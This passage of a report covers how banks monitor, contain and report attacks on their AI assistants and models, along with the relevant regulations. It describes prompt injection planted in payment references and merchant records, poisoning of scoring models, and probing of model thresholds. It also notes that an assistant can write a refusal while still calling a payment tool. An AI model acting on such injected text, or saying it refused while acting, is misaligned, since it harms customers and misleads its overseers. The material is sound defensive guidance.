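A large number of false alarms can also hide a rise in attacks. If the number of attacks in the example doubled overnight, the detector would raise about 95 more alerts on top of the usual 10,094. Random variation alone would often move the daily total by 100, so nobody would notice the increase from the total. The number of alerts that investigators confirm as real would show it more clearly, though some confirmations take weeks.

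Staging test attacks at irregular times makes a lack of alerts easier to interpret. If the detectors caught a test this morning and raise no alerts in the afternoon, the bank at least knows that the monitoring was working and could recognise that kind of attack. The dashboard should therefore show how many messages each detector has checked today and when it last caught each type of staged attack.

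## What should a firm do when a signal appears, and what do regulators require?

Most alerts about manipulation will be false, so a firm's first response should barely inconvenience an honest customer. But waiting for proof can be expensive. The thief in the earlier example went from changing an email address to making a €1,900 payment in 27 minutes. The firm therefore needs several responses, and should save the most disruptive ones for strong evidence or serious harm.

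### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | When it makes sense | Example | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | One weak signal and little at stake | Invisible characters in a question about opening hours | None |
| Slow down | Weak evidence, but the next step is hard to reverse | Hold a payment to a new payee for an hour | A short wait |
| Step-up authentication | Signs that the person may not be the customer | Confirm a new email address through the old one | An extra step |
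| Remove a tool | Signs that the assistant may act on hostile text | Let the assistant answer questions but not add payees | Some requests take longer |
| Hand over to a person | Software can't settle the case, or the customer is in distress | Pass the chat to a trained fraud agent | A wait for staff |
| Stop the system | An attack is reaching many customers and narrower steps have failed | Take the assistant offline | Everyone loses the service |

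Step-up authentication can stop a thief, but it does little against indirect prompt injection. When a customer's assistant reads a payment reference that contains malicious instructions, the real customer is still the one using the account and will pass an identity check. In that case the bank should show the exact action, including the payee's account number, on a separate screen and ask the customer to confirm it.

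*AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample procedure that depends on where the hostile text came from. If the user typed it, the firm suspends the session. If it arrived in a retrieved document, the firm filters or removes that content. If it was in an agent's configuration, the firm takes the agent offline. The distinction makes sense for a bank, because suspending a victim's session would leave the hostile text in place for the next customer.

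Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If a bank froze every account that received a suspicious payment reference, anyone could lock a stranger out of their money by sending them a one-cent payment. It would be better to quarantine the text and investigate the sender.

Disabling one tool is usually much cheaper than stopping the whole system. An assistant that handles a million messages a day would miss about 42,000 in an hour offline. If each missed message costs a customer €0.50 in inconvenience, the total is about €21,000. If 2,000 of the day's messages are requests to change contact details, disabling only that tool for an hour affects about 83 of them, which costs about €420 even at €5 each. The bank can do this only if it has built a separate switch for each tool.

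An agent that stops suddenly may leave work half done. For example, it might have cancelled a customer's rent payment without setting up the replacement. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, includes completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes in its chapter on recovery. Staff need a list of the agent's open tasks so that they can finish or reverse each one.

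### Copying the evidence before cleaning up

The Coalition for Secure AI advises firms to make forensic copies before containing an attack. Some of the containment measures it suggests, such as resetting an assistant's memory or purging its conversation history, would otherwise destroy evidence.

A bank can't always wait to copy the evidence before it acts. Holding a payment or disabling a tool destroys nothing, so the bank can do that first, then copy the evidence, and then delete the hostile text. The copy should include the logs and the searchable index from which the assistant retrieves text. A payment reference that staff have deleted from the main database may still be in that index, where the assistant can find it again. Investigators should also record who made each copy and when, in case the evidence is used in court.

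### Finding other victims and repairing the damage

The customer who complains may not be the first victim. Suppose someone reports a false login prompt on 20 March, and investigators trace it to a merchant's record that changed on 3 March. The bank should find every session in which the assistant retrieved the record during those 17 days. If there are 4,000 sessions, software can pick out the ones in which the assistant displayed a link, asked for login details or called a tool that the customer's question didn't require.

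A poisoned scoring model affects everyone scored by a version that learned from the bad data. The lender can rescore those applications with a clean version and compare the decisions. The comparison will show some approvals that should have been refusals, and some refusals of honest applicants, who won't know that the model was at fault unless the lender contacts them.

To repair a hijacked account, the bank needs to end open sessions and remove any contact details, payees or agent permissions that the thief added, as well as changing the password. It should notify the customer through contact details it held before the attack.

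When a false alarm affects an honest customer, the bank should lift the restriction, refund any late fees the restriction caused, and correct any fraud warning it has shared with other firms. It should also correct the fraud label in its own data, or the next fraud model may learn to flag similar customers.

### Turning the case into a test

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before returning a system to service. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the system is fixed. If the original attack worked 5% of the time, ten attempts on an unfixed system would all fail 60% of the time. It would take 59 failed attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

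The test should check what the system did, such as whether it sent the payment, because an assistant can write a refusal and still call the payment tool. It should also include reworded versions of the attack and similar but honest cases. After an account takeover, for example, the test could include a customer who really has replaced their phone and email address.

### Who should be in charge

A single attack on an AI assistant can involve a stolen payment, a security weakness and a model failure, so the fraud, security and model-risk teams may each assume that another team will handle it. Osborn (2026), in *Op Risk Benchmarking*, describes banks as still deciding where AI risk belongs while they rush to add it to their operational-risk frameworks.

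The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample division of responsibilities. An incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out the work. Legal staff are accountable for external communications. The sample doesn't include a fraud team or anyone responsible for recalling payments and compensating customers, so a bank would need to add both.

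A bank would probably do best to choose one incident lead in advance, with authority over all the teams. Fraud staff would trace and recall the money, security staff would preserve evidence and close the route of attack, and the model-risk team would decide whether the model is fit to return to use. The head of the affected business, such as lending or claims, would be responsible for correcting customers' cases. A duty officer should be able to disable a tool at any hour without committee approval, because the tool is easy to switch back on after a false alarm.

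If a vendor runs the assistant, the bank may not be able to disable its tools directly, so the contract should state who can disable a tool and how quickly. The bank can also keep its own way to cut off the assistant's access to customer records.

### Rehearsals and shared warnings

UK rules require many financial firms to test whether their important services could withstand severe but plausible disruption. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together firms and authorities, has a Dynamic Scenario Library of cases to help firms do this. According to the trade body UK Finance, the library also feeds into the group's register of risks to the sector, and the register's 2025 edition highlights generative AI.

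A severe but plausible case involving a firm's own AI might run like this:

1. An attacker plants text in a merchant's record that a bank's assistant retrieves.
2. For ten days, some customers who ask about a payment receive a false support number. The first complaints go to a team that handles card disputes.
3. The vendor needs two days to supply the logs, so the bank can't tell how many customers saw the number.
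4. The bank takes the assistant offline. If it normally handles 50,000 conversations a day and a tenth of those customers phone instead, the call centre receives 5,000 extra calls a day.

This would test whether complaints reach the right team, whether the vendor's deadline is acceptable and whether the bank can cope without the assistant. A one-hour outage would test very little. The Investment Association (2024), which represents UK investment managers, has a guide to such scenarios, which is also meant to help firms recognise cases too mild to test usefully. ORX, an operational-risk association, offers a handbook with four full AI scenarios based on survey data from its subscribers.

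Many official exercises concern attackers who use AI, not attacks on a firm's own AI. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, with a focus on sophisticated cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In an exercise described by UK Finance, security staff from many financial institutions practised defending against deepfakes that spread lies or cause market panic. The exercise helps firms prepare for a fake video of a chief executive, but it doesn't test whether someone could use a deepfake to open an account.

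Firms can warn each other about attacks through information-sharing centres. The main one for finance is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). After an injection, a bank could share the hostile text, the route it took and the account that sent it, so that other banks can search their own records. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing personal data before sharing and using a common format called STIX. It notes that privacy rules can discourage sharing because anonymising the data takes extra work. A bank could start by sending a short description of the method, which needs little anonymising, and add details later through a legally protected channel.

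A bank should also report the attack to the model's provider. The bank can fix its own tools and prompts, but only the provider can train the model to resist the technique.

### Reports that the law requires

No single law covers attacks on a financial firm's AI, but several general laws may require the firm to report an attack that causes enough harm. The reporting deadlines differ widely.

| Law or rule | What triggers a report | Main deadline |
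|---|---|---|
| US bank incident-notification rule | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts a bank's services or business, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that such an incident has occurred |
| US suspicious-activity rules for banks | Generally, a suspected crime involving at least $5,000, or $25,000 if the bank can't identify a suspect | 30 days after detection, or 60 without a suspect |
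| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major incident affecting information and communication technology | Four hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the firm becomes aware of it |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it |
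| Singapore's technology-risk notices | An incident with a severe and widespread effect on operations, or a material effect on customer service | One hour after discovery |

If an attack on an EU bank leaks thousands of customers' details and drains their accounts, the bank might have to report it to its financial supervisor within hours and to the data protection authority within three days. US states have their own breach-notification laws. The Coalition for Secure AI advises firms to involve lawyers because the duties vary by place and industry.

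US law forbids banks from telling the subject of a suspicious-activity report that it exists. If an AI assistant can read investigators' notes, a money launderer could find out about a report by asking the assistant. The safest solution is to give customer-facing models no access to those notes. If a criminal manipulated the model, the narrative part of the report can explain how, which would help investigators distinguish the case from ordinary fraud.

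### What US regulators advise

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to a generative chatbot that explains the score. Under the same footnote, banks should still use their wider risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems.

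The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, activities, clients, data or markets change. It doesn't list deliberate manipulation, but the same checks could reveal its effects. It also accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. A lender could do the same with a fraud model hastily repaired after an attack.

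In February 2026, the US Treasury released a voluntary AI risk framework for financial services, with 230 control objectives that each describe a policy, process or step to reduce risk. The Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, co-authored it with input from more than 100 financial organisations. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), the number of objectives that apply rises from 21 for firms that barely use AI to all 230 for firms that depend on it. The shorter lists for the two earliest stages of AI adoption are meant for firms whose AI plays no critical role or doesn't face outsiders, so a bank with a customer chatbot shouldn't rely on them. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with using it.

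The control objectives follow the structure of NIST's general AI risk framework, with 81 under "govern", 47 under "map", 59 under "measure" and 43 under "manage". The NIST headings most relevant to attacks cover security and resilience, monitoring in production, deactivating a system, and handling incidents. KPMG reports that each such heading generally has three to five objectives, so these four probably account for fewer than a tenth of the total. For each objective, the framework gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that a control works.

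American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes an objective that calls for a way to shut down systems that perform inconsistently. The article presents this as an answer to a security executive's request for automatic circuit breakers, but it would be only a partial one. The executive also wanted protection against poisoning and prompt injection, and an assistant that misleads one customer in 10,000 may look consistent. A bank would need a shutdown trigger based on individual actions as well as average performance.

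FINRA's existing rules, including those on supervision and record-keeping, still apply when US brokers use generative AI, according to *AI in the Crosshairs*, a summary by the law firm Taft. FINRA's 2026 oversight report also recommends that brokers monitor prompts, responses and outputs, and consider how criminals might use AI against them or their customers. These recommendations aren't binding, but Taft warns that they could become standards for judging firms.

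In May, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a risk report that named data poisoning, cybersecurity and validation among the challenges of advanced AI. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the report supported banks' cautious use of generative and agentic AI and suggested that banks might extend that use to material financial decisions. The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about how banks manage AI models, a request that creates no duties.

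### What EU law requires

DORA has been binding on most types of financial firm since January 2025. It covers all information technology, so it applies to a chatbot whether or not the chatbot counts as a "model". Firms must manage technology risks, record incidents, test their systems and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers.

An incident normally counts as major only if it affects critical services and meets a further condition. It must either involve successful malicious access that could cause data loss or meet at least two other criteria, such as costs above €100,000 or an effect on more than 10% of the service's customers. Smaller incidents can count together if they share an apparent root cause and recur within six months. A bank that records twelve poisoned payment references as unrelated complaints might therefore fail to realize that it must report them.

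DORA is less clear about an assistant that misuses its own valid access. The law defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. The better reading is probably that a stranger who can direct the assistant has compromised the system, whatever the access log shows, though a bank might argue that nobody broke in.

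The AI Act deals with attacks more directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. In consumer finance, these are mainly systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud-detection systems from the credit-scoring category, and also exempts biometric checks used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A motor insurer's claims model or an ordinary banking chatbot would usually fall outside the high-risk rules as well. So the Act's strictest security duties don't apply to many of the systems that criminals have most reason to attack.

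High-risk systems must record events automatically and resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Firms that use these systems must monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents, which the provider must report. A bank that builds its own credit model may have the duties of both provider and user.

The original text of the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used for credit scoring. Lenders should check the amended text before planning around either date.

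### The UK, Singapore and international guidance

UK regulators rely mainly on general rules. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI that covers governance, vulnerability management, third parties, protection, and response and recovery. UK Finance reports that a forthcoming consultation on technology risk will consider cyber threats from frontier AI. In June, the UK resilience group CMORG warned that firms may need to fix vulnerabilities in days instead of weeks (A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026)). Faster repairs help against intruders, but prompt injection may have no equivalent patch, so a bank may have to remove a tool instead.

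Singapore's one-hour deadline is the shortest in the table, and it leaves no time to work out who is responsible for reporting. Its central bank has also consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial firms, and KPMG lists those guidelines among the sources for the US framework.

In its June consultation, the Financial Stability Board lists 12 sound practices, including adding AI scenarios to cyber exercises and sharing relevant information. The Board describes them as a menu rather than an international standard, and they aren't binding. A firm that follows all 12 still has to meet local legal requirements.

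### Do the existing rules suffice?

Defenders of the current approach argue that regulators don't need a separate rule for every technology. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks' existing duties still apply to generative AI and that no fixed framework could keep up with it. The article also says full validation before launch is nearly impossible for systems whose behaviour changes later. Fixed rules might harm security if they kept banks from using AI to defend themselves. Guidance does date quickly. The February framework cites US model-risk guidance that regulators replaced two months later.

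Critics reply that general duties leave firms to guess what is good enough. Another article in American Banker complains that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The growth is measured from a year before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence about banks, but the insurance gaps could matter to a bank that expects its policy to cover a manipulated assistant.

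Some officials share part of this concern. According to Goodwin, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for assessing whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future". UK lawmakers accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach, but the Bank disagreed and pointed to its own tests (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Those tests focus on whether AI agents might all trade the same way, which is a different problem from criminals manipulating a customer's assistant.

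In City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'*, UK finance leaders complain that they have less practical guidance than US firms. The research behind the article includes interviews with 27 senior leaders, but it comes from Zango, which sells compliance services. Zango's chief executive told SecurityBrief UK that the sector lacks a shared standard for putting AI governance into practice.

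Both sides have a point, because they are partly discussing different things. Existing law gives firms strong reasons to prevent theft of money, data leaks and long outages, whatever the cause. It gives them much less reason to report an attack that caused little harm. New reporting rules are therefore easier to justify than a long list of required technical controls, which could soon be out of date.

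### Attacks that nobody may have to report

The table gives examples of attacks that could fall outside the reporting duties. Whether a firm must report a real attack would depend on the facts and the country.

| Attack | Why it may not require a report |
|---|---|
| A hostile payment reference that the assistant ignores | It causes no loss, leak or disruption |
| Twenty loan quotes used to find a model's threshold | The person used a public service, and no money has moved |
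| A scoring model copied through its answers | The model still works, and no customer data has leaked |
| An assistant that reveals a fraud threshold | The threshold is a business secret, not personal data |
| A $900 payment redirected by a forged invoice at a US bank | The amount is below the usual threshold for a suspicious-activity report |

A firm in the EU might have to report the last case, because the duty there to report suspected proceeds of crime has no minimum amount. But the firm might describe the case as ordinary invoice fraud and never mention the assistant.

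These attacks can be early stages of more serious fraud, because a copied model or a known threshold can help a fraudster prepare hundreds of false applications. If five banks each see a few strange payment references, each may have too little evidence to recognise a campaign that would be obvious from their combined records.

If firms had to report every suspected attempt, the bank in the earlier example would send its regulator about 10,000 false alarms a day. A narrower duty could cover only confirmed cases in which outside text made a model take or attempt an unauthorised action, whether or not anyone lost money. DORA already lets firms report significant cyber threats voluntarily, so EU supervisors could collect such cases without waiting for a new law.
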